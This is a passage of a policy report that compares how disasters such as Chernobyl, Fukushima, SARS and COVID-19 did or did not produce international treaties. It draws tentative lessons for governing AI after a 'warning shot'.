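The duty covers only information the government has at the time, so the government does not have to wait until it understands the accident. It must update its report at suitable intervals and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected states.

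The early notification convention does not require states to report a serious fault that released no radioactive material and was never likely to. An operator who stops a reactor just before its core melts may have learned something every other operator needs to know, but foreign governments do not need to protect their populations from a release. *Chernobyl*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, recommended amending the convention to cover incidents as well as accidents. The IAEA's 1983 reporting system already covered incidents, but reporting was voluntary. Governments kept incident reporting separate from accident notification and made only accident notification binding.

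### Asking for help and paying for it

Under the assistance convention, a state that needs help after a nuclear accident or other radiation emergency can ask any other party, the IAEA or another international organisation, even if the emergency began in another country. It describes what it needs, and the state it has asked must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms. The convention requires only an answer, so states remain free to refuse, as they were under the 1984 guidelines, which said explicitly that nobody was obliged to give or accept assistance.

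Parties must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts, equipment and materials they could provide. The country receiving help keeps overall control of the operation on its territory, while the leader of the visiting team directs that team's staff and equipment.

The negotiators changed the guidelines' rule on costs, under which the country receiving help would normally repay the country that gave it. The convention allows a state to offer help free of charge. In deciding whether to do so, the state must consider where the accident began and the particular needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. If the two countries agree on repayment, the receiving country pays for services and expenses. The wider membership of the 1986 meeting probably explains the change. Only 22 states had helped write the 1984 guidelines, and the 62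 in Vienna included many that might suffer from a nuclear accident without ever owning a reactor.

People sent to help in a foreign disaster need legal protection, since a mistaken decision about evacuation or decontamination could lead to lawsuits. The receiving country therefore agrees not to sue them over harm caused during the assistance, and takes responsibility for claims by others. It also compensates the assisting side for deaths, injuries and lost equipment, unless the person responsible committed wilful misconduct. The helpers are immune from arrest and exempt from most taxes.

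A state could join without accepting these protections. Algeria, for example, opted out of the immunities, the rules on claims and the binding settlement of disputes, according to the list of declarations in the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. The opt-outs made it easier to join, but they mean that a team might have to negotiate its legal position before it leaves home, which is the delay the convention was supposed to prevent.

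### Military accidents and the absence of penalties

The notification convention applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located". Moser reads this to include military and mobile reactors, which would cover those on submarines and warships. The convention's list of facilities and activities does not mention nuclear weapons or nuclear tests.

Under Article 3, a compromise that does not mention weapons, states "may notify" other governments of accidents outside the convention's list. A weapon that broke open in a plane crash could contaminate a neighbouring country just as a reactor could, but its owner would have no duty to report the accident. Moser called this omission regrettable and attributed it to the nuclear powers' refusal to accept international rules for their armed forces. All five powers stated in 1986 that they would voluntarily apply the convention to all their nuclear activities.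 A government that broke this promise would have to explain itself, but the promise gave other states no legal right to be told.

Neither convention contains penalties, so a government that hides an accident owes no fine and loses no rights under the treaty. Other parties can demand consultations and, if a dispute lasts a year, take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. Any state could opt out of arbitration and the court's jurisdiction when it joined, and IAEA records show that Bulgaria did so on the day the conventions opened for signature. The 1984 guidelines had provided for arbitration without such an opt-out, but they were not binding.

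The conventions also did not address who would pay for damage abroad. The IAEA's existing treaty on compensation for nuclear damage had ten parties in 1987, not including the Soviet Union. In March 1987 an IAEA committee agreed to work first on linking that treaty to a similar Western European one, and treated a global convention on what states themselves might owe as a longer-term possibility. Governments adopted the link in 1988, but revising the liability treaties and negotiating two new ones took until 2004. The notification treaty was ready five months after the accident because warning other countries costs very little.

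The main deterrent to concealing an accident is the chance of being found out. Radioactive material can be measured far from its source, and the Swedish discovery at Forsmark showed that a government could not keep a large release secret for long. The convention is weaker for smaller or ambiguous releases, because other countries may never detect them.

### Soviet interests and the IAEA's standing

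The Soviet government at first said little about Chernobyl and played down the damage. Within a month its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was calling for "an international regime for the safe development" of nuclear energy under the IAEA. His statement appears in an IAEA document dated 20 May, the day before the agency's Board decided to draft the conventions.

Neighbouring governments could measure the fallout for themselves, so silence only made Soviet officials look dishonest as well as careless. The Soviet Union also intended to keep using nuclear power. Moser counted 17 or 18 reactors of the Chernobyl type still in service there in 1989. Publicly supporting a treaty allowed Gorbachev to present the accident as a problem for all nuclear countries, and it suited his policy of greater openness, known as glasnost.

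Moscow also gave up little by agreeing. It did not have to compensate anyone, let in foreign inspectors or report accidents with nuclear weapons, and the other nuclear states took on the same duties. This makes it hard to say how far Soviet interests changed, especially as Moscow had already taken part in the discussions that led to the guidelines. The clearest change was that Moscow became willing to admit to an accident that had already happened, and the states then agreed on the treaty terms without much of a struggle.

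Western governments had their own reasons for wanting the conventions. The IAEA lawyers describe them partly as an attempt to rebuild public confidence in nuclear energy. President Reagan told the special session in September that the accident showed the need for "a collective international focus" on nuclear safety. The United States had proposed a convention a few years earlier.

The Option Space argues that the two conventions would probably not have come about without the IAEA, or at least not nearly as quickly. Its best argument is that the Soviet Union already belonged to the agency, whereas the OECD, a group of rich democracies with its own nuclear body, excluded it. A conference called by Western states would have looked like a trial of the Soviet Union, and Western governments might not have trusted one called by Moscow. The UN's disaster relief office had little technical knowledge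 of reactors.

The agency's procedures mattered too. Its Board could order a draft less than four weeks after the explosion, and its General Conference could adopt a treaty without a separate diplomatic conference. Its staff knew the guidelines, and it could take on new tasks, such as relaying warnings, without anyone having to create and pay for a new organisation. The Option Space supports its case by citing the years governments spent on general treaties about the law of the sea and treaty-making, but those covered many more issues, so they do not show how long a notification treaty would have taken elsewhere. A few affected countries could have signed bilateral agreements with Moscow fairly soon, but such agreements could not have brought in countries from both blocs and most of the developing world by September.

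### Why reactor safety took until 1994

The 1986 conventions cover what governments do once an accident has begun. States did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which sets rules to prevent accidents, until 17 June 1994, more than eight years after the explosion.

Governments had long treated reactor safety as a domestic matter. The IAEA lawyers contrast power stations with ships and aircraft, which move between countries and had been under binding international rules for decades. A port can refuse entry to an unsafe foreign ship, which gave the United States leverage over European liners after the *Titanic* sank. A government cannot turn away a reactor in another country, even though fallout from it could cross the border. The IAEA published safety standards, but each national regulator decided whether to use them.

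Chernobyl weakened the idea that a country's nuclear safety was its own business, but the type of reactor gave governments an argument against common rules. The reactors used graphite to slow neutrons and water for cooling, and had no steel and concrete shell to contain a release. Moser wrote that hardly any other country had allowed plants like them, and that their dangers were not comparable to those of other designs. Western regulators could conclude that they had nothing to fix at home. A binding standard strict enough to exclude the design would have forced Soviet officials to close or rebuild reactors that supplied their electricity. Both sides could accept a duty to warn of accidents much more easily than an outside judgement on their plants.

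The technical work was also less ready. The agency's standards filled many volumes written by engineers, and lawyers could not simply turn them into treaty articles. Experts first had to extract a short set of basic principles, the Safety Fundamentals. Norbert Pelzer, a German nuclear lawyer writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA collection, says this allowed lawyers and engineers to understand each other in negotiations. The equivalent document for notification had existed since 1985.

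Political conditions improved after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Western governments now worried about ageing Soviet-designed reactors in countries that wanted Western money and advice. An IAEA conference in September 1991 backed a common approach to safety, and drafting began the next year.

The 1994 convention covers civil nuclear power stations on land. Parties must have an independent regulator, a licensing system and emergency plans, and must give operators the main responsibility for safety. They must review existing plants and urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If a plant cannot be brought up to standard, the government should plan to close it "as soon as practically possible", but may take the country's energy needs and the cost into account. That clause let countries with Chernobyl-type reactors join without a fixed closing date. The preamble places responsibility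 for safety on the state where the plant is, and commits parties to general principles rather than detailed standards.

Enforcement consists of peer review. Each government writes a report on how it meets its obligations, and the others study it and send questions. They then discuss it at a meeting, which must be held at least every three years. The debates are confidential, but the parties publish an agreed summary. If governments disagree about what the convention means, they consult each other at one of these meetings, without a court or arbitrator.

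Pelzer calls the Convention on Nuclear Safety an "incentive convention" because it combines binding obligations with the looser methods of non-binding codes. In his view, states would accept no other kind of treaty on nuclear safety. Peer review was already familiar. The IAEA had been sending review teams to plants since 1982, and after Chernobyl, plant operators around the world formed an association whose members inspect one another's plants. They modelled it on the American institute set up after Three Mile Island.

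Peer review is useful where governments would refuse inspection. Officials can discuss weak points more openly in private, as American and Soviet naval officers did at their annual reviews, and a regulator can use foreign criticism to win money or authority at home. But peer review depends on honest reports and on colleagues willing to embarrass one another, and a government that ignores the criticism faces no legal consequence. Japan had been a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety for years before the accident at Fukushima.

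## Fukushima and COVID-19: large shocks with weak or slow results

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The cooling systems failed, three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people fled. The accident has the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear events, the same as Chernobyl. Governments responded with a voluntary action plan and, four years later, a non-binding declaration. COVID-19, which emerged at the end of 2019, killed millions of people, but governments took more than five years to adopt a treaty on pandemics and left its most disputed part for later.

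### An action plan with voluntary reviews

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety already covered most of what went wrong in Japan. Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, judges that Japan had apparently not met its duties on independent regulation and plant siting. Yet Japan reported to the other parties in 2010 that it had implemented the convention. Documents described in Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* show that in 2008 the other parties criticised Japan for being slow to reform a reporting system found to use falsified inspection data. They also urged it to review how well its reactors would withstand earthquakes, but they had no power to make it act.

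In June 2011 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, asked a conference of ministers in Vienna for stronger checks. He proposed that the agency review one nuclear plant in ten, chosen at random, over about three years (IAEA, 2011). Governments could consent in advance, so nobody would have to amend a treaty. Amano also wanted the agency to analyse how an accident might develop. During Fukushima it had largely been limited to passing on information that Japan had confirmed.

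By September the proposal for random reviews had been dropped. According to Ahram Online's *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened*, under one draft of the action plan countries would "commit to periodically invite peer reviews", while the next only "strongly encouraged" them to host reviews voluntarily. Diplomats said the United States, India, Pakistan and China were among the countries stressing the primary role of national authorities. France, which exports reactors, wanted stricter international action. According to Lysenko (2011), in *Is the Nuclear Renaissance Over*, Argentina and Brazil had feared in June that the leading nuclear countries would impose rigid standards on newcomers.

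The IAEA's Board approved the plan on 13 September. Switzerland called it "a considerable step backwards" from what many states had wanted in June, according to AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011). The American ambassador said that countries should first complete their own safety assessments and use existing programmes. The agency's General Conference endorsed the plan on 22 September, 195 days after the accident, whereas governments had adopted two treaties 153 days after Chernobyl.

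### The Swiss amendment

Russia was among the governments that at first wanted binding rules. At the June conference, Kirienko, the head of its state nuclear company, proposed amending the safety convention to require countries to meet the IAEA's voluntary standards (Kirienko 2011, *Statement by the Director-General*). He also wanted to add rules on the timing and content of warnings to the 1986 notification convention.

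In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower change to the safety convention, after consulting engineers, regulators and diplomats from more than 50 countries. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) reproduces the proposal's two sentences. The first would have required governments to ensure that nuclear plants were designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminated land outside the site for a long time. The second said that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants".

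Countries with old reactors objected to the second sentence. Designers can include a structure to hold molten fuel in a new reactor, but adding one to a plant built decades earlier may be impossible or extremely expensive. Hibbs reports that American experts expected many older units to close if the convention required major rebuilding.

European regulators were already demanding costly work. The French utility EDF was spending about €10 billion ($13 billion) on 59 reactors, or about $220 million each, including reinforced bunkers for backup power. American companies expected to spend about $3 billion on roughly 100 reactors, or about $30 million each, largely on portable generators and cooling reserves. Cheap natural gas was already making American nuclear plants less competitive, and the industry also feared that the amendment would make the United States look less serious about safety.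 Whether the cheaper equipment was adequate remained disputed, so the cost gap alone does not show that American plants were less safe.

In April 2014 the parties voted by a two-thirds majority to hold a conference on the Swiss proposal, which surprised the American delegation. Diplomats told Bloomberg that by October the United States and Russia were working together to block the amendment, although their relations had collapsed over Ukraine. Russia's position had changed a great deal since 2011. One possible reason is that its new export designs could meet strict targets more easily than its older plants at home, which included 11 Chernobyl-type reactors. The same diplomats said China and India gave the Swiss some support because they were mostly building new reactors.

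Opponents also argued that years of parliamentary votes on an amendment would delay improvements, according to *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). An amendment needed a two-thirds majority to pass and ratification by three-quarters of the parties, or 58 of 77, to take effect. A similar delay had already happened with a 2005 amendment to a convention on protecting nuclear material, which still had too few ratifications to take effect ten years later. But some governments making this argument did not want the new duty at all, and a slow amendment would not have stopped anyone from upgrading plants in the meantime.

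Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, explains in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* that Switzerland gave up the amendment because winning a vote would have been counterproductive. The United States, China and India could have declined to ratify it, leaving many of the world's reactors outside the stricter rule. Most of the countries ready to vote for it either had no nuclear plants or already imposed similar requirements.

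### The Vienna Declaration

The conference opened on 9 February 2015 and finished the same day, because a working group under the Argentine ambassador, Rafael Grossi, had prepared a compromise. All the parties present adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. It has three principles:

- New plants are to be designed, sited and built to prevent accidents and to avoid releases large enough to require long-term protective measures.
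- Governments are to have existing plants assessed regularly, and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements are to follow in good time.
- National rules are to take the IAEA's safety standards into account.

Wanner pointed out that the principle on new plants is more specific than the Swiss text. The principle on old plants adds less, because the 1994 convention already required all reasonably practicable improvements. France's regulator complained that the declaration did not strengthen anyone's legal obligations. The Russian delegate, Berdennikov, named keeping the convention intact among the main results for Russia (*Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov*, 2015).

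The declaration did change the convention's peer reviews. Governments agreed to describe in their national reports how they were applying the principles, starting with the 2017 review meeting. This continued in 2026, when the United Arab Emirates covered the principles in its presentation, according to Gulf News' *UAE showcases nuclear safety progress at international review meeting*. A government that ignores the principles may therefore face awkward questions, but it does not violate a treaty by doing so.

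### Why Fukushima produced less than Chernobyl

Much of the damage stayed in Japan. Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms* cites an early Japanese estimate that Fukushima released about a tenth as much radioactive material into the air as Chernobyl, and the wind carried most of it over the Pacific. The two accidents have the same severity rating despite this difference. No foreign government had to deal with contamination on the scale that parts of Europe did in 1986, so most had less reason to demand new duties from others.

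Governments had also already written the easiest rules. Pelzer (2011), in *Does the Fukushima Nuclear Incident Require a Revision*, told the June conference that only fragments of the international framework had existed when Chernobyl exploded. By 2011 there was a framework, and he saw no urgent need for new law. He also warned that a failed attempt to amend a treaty would weaken it. Cavoski (2013), by contrast, found the convention's monitoring ineffective and its safety rules in need of amendment. Japan's record before the accident supports her on monitoring. But governments are less embarrassed by a rule that works badly than by a missing one, and Pelzer was right that they would not feel the same urgency as after Chernobyl.

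A fair comparison of Fukushima with Chernobyl has to separate warning from prevention. On prevention, Chernobyl led only to general duties, eight years later. The proposals of 2011 and 2013 would have tightened those duties at much greater cost. Governments did not adopt them, but cost cannot be the only reason, because governments did not adopt Russia's cheap proposal on warnings either.

Fukushima helped bring an older treaty into force. Japan had belonged to none of the international conventions on compensation for nuclear damage, which could have caused serious disputes if the fallout had harmed its neighbours. In January 2015, partly because of American pressure, it joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, a 1997 treaty that sets up an international fund for victims. This brought the treaty into force three months later.

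### SARS and the 2005 health regulations

The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) lets the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of its member states, adopt binding regulations on the international spread of disease. By the 1990s, the 1969 International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 1995, after outbreaks of cholera in Peru and plague in India, the Assembly asked for a revision. Officials tested a system for reporting groups of symptoms, but it did not work well and the revision lost momentum.

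SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002. Chinese officials did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. The International Health Regulations then in force did not require them to report it, because the regulations did not cover new diseases. WHO issued global alerts and advised against travel to affected places, including Toronto, although the regulations did not clearly authorize it to do either. About 8,000 people fell ill and nearly 800 died before WHO declared the outbreak contained in July, four months after its first global alert.

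In May 2003, while the outbreak was still under way, the Assembly set up a working group of governments to finish the revision. WHO circulated a draft in January 2004, and the Assembly adopted the new regulations on 23 May 2005. They took effect in June 2007.

The new regulations replaced the list of three diseases with a test. A government must assess whether an event is serious, is unusual, could spread across borders, or might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask a government to verify them. It used this power on 1 January 2020, when it asked China about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and China replied two days later.

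Specialists had already been discussing a broader duty to report since the 1990s. SARS showed ministers of health and trade how one government's delay could harm other countries. WHO's improvised alerts also worked during the outbreak, which gave negotiators a tested practice to write into law. Fear of bird flu, which was killing people in Southeast Asia by 2004, kept up the pressure after SARS had ended.

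The legal form also helped, because WHO regulations bind every member state unless it objects by a deadline, much like SOLAS amendments under tacit acceptance. Governments did not have to go through a long round of ratifications while memories of SARS faded.

### A treaty without a draft

COVID-19 was a much larger shock. The official count is more than seven million deaths, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020, but governments chose their own responses, from voluntary measures in Sweden to compulsory mass quarantine in China. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply, and the international scheme to share vaccines fell far short of its aims.

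European leaders proposed a pandemic treaty in late 2020. On 1 December 2021 a special session of the Assembly agreed to negotiate one, but the delegates had no text to work from, and the first full draft appeared only in February 2023. They did have a partial model in a non-binding arrangement, limited to influenza, that exchanged virus samples for access to vaccines. That arrangement took four years of talks, which followed Indonesia's decision in 2007 to stop sharing bird flu samples because it expected companies to use them for vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

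The negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline, and the Assembly gave them another year. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the Assembly approved the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, including Russia, Italy and Poland. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day.

The agreement requires governments to plan for pandemics, improve surveillance and protect health workers. They must also promote the transfer of technology to make medicines, on terms that both sides accept, and set up a network to distribute supplies. Many of these duties depend on a country's resources or its national law. Wilkinson and colleagues criticise the agreement because critical guidance on fair access to vaccines and on long-term funding is missing or non-binding. The agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

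The United States took no part in the final talks. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, which took effect a year later. The American absence weakens the agreement, particularly on vaccines, because several of the largest manufacturers are American.

The agreement outlines how countries would share dangerous pathogens and what they would receive in return, but governments left the details to an annex. Laboratories would share samples and genetic sequences quickly. In a pandemic, manufacturers that joined the system would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to settle the contracts, the payments and who may use the genetic data. Poorer countries want guaranteed benefits before they hand over samples, while countries with large drug industries worry that obligations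 will discourage research.

The Assembly asked a new working group to submit the annex to its May 2026 session. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 states must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. A dispute over the annex can therefore delay the whole agreement.

### The 2024 amendments

Governments also negotiated amendments to the International Health Regulations while they worked on the pandemic treaty. The World Health Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, a few days after the treaty talks missed their deadline. They allow the head of WHO to declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the existing international emergency. They also require each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and they create a committee to support implementation and a mechanism to help poorer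 countries find funding.

The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025 for the states that had not objected. The United States had made some of the first proposals in 2022, but it formally rejected the amendments in July 2025, under a new president.

| Text | Work began | Adopted | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised health regulations | 1995 | May 2005 | For all members that did not object, from June 2007 |
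| Amendments to the regulations | 2022 | June 2024 | For all members that did not object, from September 2025 |
| Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 | After 60 ratifications, which cannot begin before the annex is adopted |

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 produced "little or no durable international architecture". That is too harsh, since the amendments are binding law in most of the world. But they extend rules governments had already accepted and do not settle who gets vaccines.

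### Testing the explanations

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the weak response to COVID-19 partly to the virus's disputed origin. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether it passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory. The dispute damaged relations between Washington and Beijing, but it does not explain why governments struggled longest over duties to share vaccines and samples, which would make sense whatever the origin. The cause of the Fukushima accident was broadly clear within days, yet governments still refused binding rules.

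Blaming a country has also had mixed results. China was widely blamed for concealing SARS, and governments responded by agreeing on a reporting duty that also bound China. In 2020 the accusation that China had concealed COVID-19 became part of its rivalry with the United States, and Trump used it as a reason to leave WHO. After Fukushima, foreign regulators could attribute the accident to a tsunami and weak Japanese oversight, and conclude that their own old reactors were safe enough.

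Unequal harm is a good explanation for Fukushima, because most of the damage fell on the country that already had the strongest reason to change. It is a poor explanation for SARS, which also hit only a few places hard. COVID-19 reached every country, but access to vaccines was very unequal, and the unfinished annex deals with that inequality. How an agreement distributes its burdens seems to matter at least as much as how the harm was distributed. The duty to report disease was a light burden for almost every country, while the Swiss amendment would have placed a heavy one on a few, and the pathogen system would place much of its burden on the few countries with large vaccine industries.

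Weak institutions are a less convincing explanation. WHO could not compel governments during COVID-19, as Wilkinson and colleagues emphasise, but it had even less legal authority during SARS. The IAEA had more staff, more standards and a longer record of plant reviews in 2011 than in 1986. Both organisations could host negotiations and supply experts, but neither could make a powerful member accept a duty it did not want.

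Attention faded during the pandemic talks. WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, two years before the Assembly adopted the treaty, and by then many voters had turned against pandemic measures. The SARS outbreak had also been over for almost two years when governments adopted the 2005 regulations, but they were resuming years of earlier work and did not need to ratify the result. After Fukushima, governments removed the mandatory reviews within six months, while engineers were still trying to stop the leaks. The Swiss amendment came later, but it was only two sentences long and was ready for adoption more than a year before the conference, so it did not fail for lack of time or a text.

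## What the cases share and where they differ

Governments adopted two treaties within five months of Chernobyl but took more than five years to agree on one after COVID-19. The table compares the main cases, including two that led only to non-binding texts. The lag runs from the shock to the day governments signed or adopted the text. For SARS it starts with WHO's first global alert, and for COVID-19 with WHO's declaration of an emergency.

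| Shock | Agreement | Lag (months) | Entry into force | Earlier draft | Standing body | Harm across borders | Clear cause | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, April 1912 | SOLAS convention, January 1914 | 21 | Planned for July 1915; not applied as planned | For radio only | None | Yes, on the high seas | Yes | The inner hull US senators wanted |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963 | Under 8 | Same day | Yes, inside disarmament plans | Geneva disarmament committee | No | Yes | The rest of the disarmament plans |
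| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 9 | October 1963 | Yes, August 1962 | Geneva disarmament committee | Not from the crisis, but from earlier fallout | Yes | Underground tests |
| Sea of Japan collisions, May 1967 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972 | 60 | Same day | None known | None | Damage to warships only | Yes | Fixed distances, submarines |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | IAEA guidelines, January 1984 | 58 | Never binding | Model agreements, 1967 | IAEA | Almost none | Yes | Any binding duty |
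| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two accident conventions, September 1986 | 5 | October 1986 and February 1987 | Yes, 1984 and 1985 | IAEA | Yes | Yes | Weapons, prevention, compensation |
| SARS, March 2003 | Revised health regulations, May 2005 | 26 | June 2007 | Partly, since 1995 | WHO | Yes | Yes | Power to compel governments |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Vienna Declaration, February 2015 | 47 | Never binding | Swiss text, 2013 | IAEA | Little | Yes | Binding standards and reviews |
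| COVID-19, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 64 | Needs an annex and 60 ratifications | No | WHO | Yes | No | Terms for sharing pathogens and vaccines |

### Ready texts and missing parts

The Chernobyl conventions, the hotline and the test ban followed their crises most quickly, and in all three cases a similar text already existed. By contrast, the delegates negotiating the pandemic treaty waited 14 months for a full draft.

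A ready text can save months of negotiation, but it does not make governments want an agreement. Khrushchev refused the partial test ban for about half a year after the Cuban crisis, and Switzerland's two-sentence amendment failed after Fukushima. The two navies apparently had no draft of the naval agreement, yet they needed only two sessions of nine days to negotiate it. Most of the five years had passed before Moscow agreed to talk.

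The quick agreements also required few concessions from the parties and exposed few of their secrets. They included a teleprinter line, a duty to warn neighbours and a test ban that let both superpowers continue testing underground. Negotiators usually left out or postponed any terms that a government they needed would not accept.

How much a rule would burden a government seems to matter more than whether it requires, prohibits or permits something. In *The Study of International Regimes*, Levy and colleagues expected states to argue most over requirements, less over prohibitions and least over permissions. The table gives this idea little support. Governments accepted within months a requirement to warn other countries of an accident, while a prohibition on underground tests has still not entered into force.

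The time from signature to entry into force varies just as much. Knapp and Franses (2009) found that the major maritime conventions on safety, pollution, rescue and work took an average of 3.1 years from adoption to enter into force. The hotline, the naval agreement and the 1986 notification convention, by contrast, were all in force within about a month. Knapp and Franses also found that safety was more likely to improve as more parties ratified a convention, so early entry into force may achieve little until the key states have joined.

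### Five proposed conditions

Writers who look to these cases for guidance on AI have tried to name the conditions under which a shock leads to an agreement. A recent review of warning shots, written for specialists in AI governance, gives five:

- an existing institution with the expertise to draft a treaty and the standing to call governments together;
- unambiguous evidence of what caused the harm;
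- harm that crosses borders and gives several countries a direct stake;
- political interests that line up well enough to overcome rivalry;
- technical or policy solutions that are ready to use.

Chernobyl meets all five, but that is weak confirmation because the review derived its conditions partly from Chernobyl. Other cases are a harder test.

The *Titanic* case does not meet the condition on institutions. According to Charlebois's history of the IMO, its founding convention entered into force in 1958, 46 years after the sinking. The two navies that negotiated in 1971 and 1972 had no standing body either. Three Mile Island, Fukushima and COVID-19 each fell within the work of an established organisation, but the results were weak or slow. An institution can save time. The IAEA's Board ordered a draft 25 days after Chernobyl, whereas the London conference on safety at sea opened 19 months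 after the *Titanic* sank.

The near-misses do not meet the condition on harm. The Cuban crisis did no damage to third countries, and the naval collisions did minor damage to a few warships, but agreements followed both. Counting the harm that governments feared would include these cases, but it would also include the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, and the superpowers negotiated nothing in response to those.

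Attribution was clear in every case in the table except COVID-19, so it cannot explain why some agreements came quickly and others slowly. Attribution involves knowing where a danger came from and why it arose. Knowing the source is enough for a duty to warn, like the one adopted in 1986. Agreement on causes matters more for rules on prevention, because a government can reject a costly safety standard by arguing that the accident had a purely local cause.

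Every binding agreement in the table meets the condition of political alignment, but states join treaties only when they want to, so citing alignment as a cause risks restating the result. Using it as an explanation requires evidence of what governments wanted before they agreed. Some evidence exists, such as Gorbachev's early call for an international regime after Chernobyl and the American preference for national responsibility after Fukushima.

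Of the five conditions, having a solution ready best fits the cases in the table, with the exceptions already given. But nine cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. The conditions also affect one another; for instance, solutions often come from institutions such as the IAEA. The review offers its list of conditions only as a rough guide.

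### The 2008 financial crisis and WannaCry

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, start from the financial crisis of 2007–08, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. They name four factors that decide how far a crisis leads to effective governance: how leaders frame the event, who has legitimate authority to act, whether institutions exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main actors' incentives line up. They think the response to the financial crisis met four conditions: harm that fell on all the major economies alike, existing institutions, a shared understanding of the cause, and concentrated authority. In their view, a future crisis is most likely to bring lasting rules if it presents an undeniable problem and hurts all the major powers equally, in a field with trusted experts and existing ways to coordinate.

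The financial crisis began with the collapse of the American market for subprime mortgages, home loans to riskier borrowers. Losses spread between banks until lending froze in many countries, and more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared. Central banks and finance ministries lent emergency money and guaranteed banks' debts. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. Regulators also agreed on Basel III, whose rules include requirements on capital, the money a bank needs to absorb losses. Banks that score above a set threshold for their importance to the world economy automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements.

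These reforms support the claim that crises work largely through existing institutions. They are weaker evidence about treaties, because Basel III is a standard that countries write into their own rules without ratifying a treaty. The harm was also spread less evenly across countries than the list of conditions suggests. Canada follows Basel III, for example, although none of its large banks failed.

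The same conditions fit the other cases unevenly. Chernobyl and SARS both led to binding rules, although they hurt some countries far more than others. Authority was concentrated in the case of the hotline, which two leaders could settle between them, but not in the case of the Chernobyl conventions, which experts from 62 states adopted by consensus.

Wilkinson and colleagues also point out a drawback of acting quickly. Rich countries dominated the bodies that wrote the financial rules, and many poorer countries that suffered from the crisis had little influence. The 1986 meeting in Vienna was quick even though many countries without reactors took part, but it covered a much narrower subject than global banking.

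WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to release them. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a web domain name. British hospitals cancelled appointments and diverted ambulances, and the attack cost the health service £92 million. Estimates put the worldwide cost at about $8 billion. Investigators later traced the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

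After the attack, Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed between states. Wilkinson and colleagues say this was because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. But they credit the attack with making it clearer that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits. That principle is part of the voluntary United Nations norms that experts had begun to develop by 2015.

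A simpler explanation for the lack of a treaty is that governments could protect their own hospitals without anyone else's consent, much as American officials could replace a faulty chip in a warning computer without consulting Moscow. Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw two months before the attack, and any organisation that installed it was safe. An agreement would also have done little to restrain North Korea unless North Korea had joined and complied.

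### Shocks that led to no treaty

Histories of safety rules often start with the rules and look back for the disasters behind them. They leave out the disasters after which nothing changed, so they can't show how often a disaster leads to a rule. Marine Technology News, for example, lists disasters at sea that helped bring about international agreements, among them the 1967 oil spill from the tanker *Torrey Canyon* off the French and Cornish coasts. Governments adopted a convention on liability for oil pollution in 1969 and MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, in 1973. Charlebois writes that large incidents most often lead quickly to new or amended regulation. That may well be true of shipping since the IMO began work, but a list of disasters that led to agreements can't show it.

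Selection makes it hard to tell from these cases whether shocks cause agreements. To find out, researchers have to compare how often governments agree after a shock with how often they agree at other times. They need a record of shocks without agreements and agreements without shocks, as well as some count of the dangers that governments ignored in quiet years, which is hard even to define. Levy and colleagues made the related complaint that most research on international institutions consisted of single cases or comparisons of a few.

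The two accounts written with AI in mind avoid part of the problem. Wilkinson and colleagues chose cases with different kinds of response and treat COVID-19 as a failure, and the review of warning shots includes Three Mile Island. The review's other criteria were that events be well documented and often cited in AI debates. People tend to cite events that changed something, so forgotten near-misses and local disasters had little chance of being chosen.

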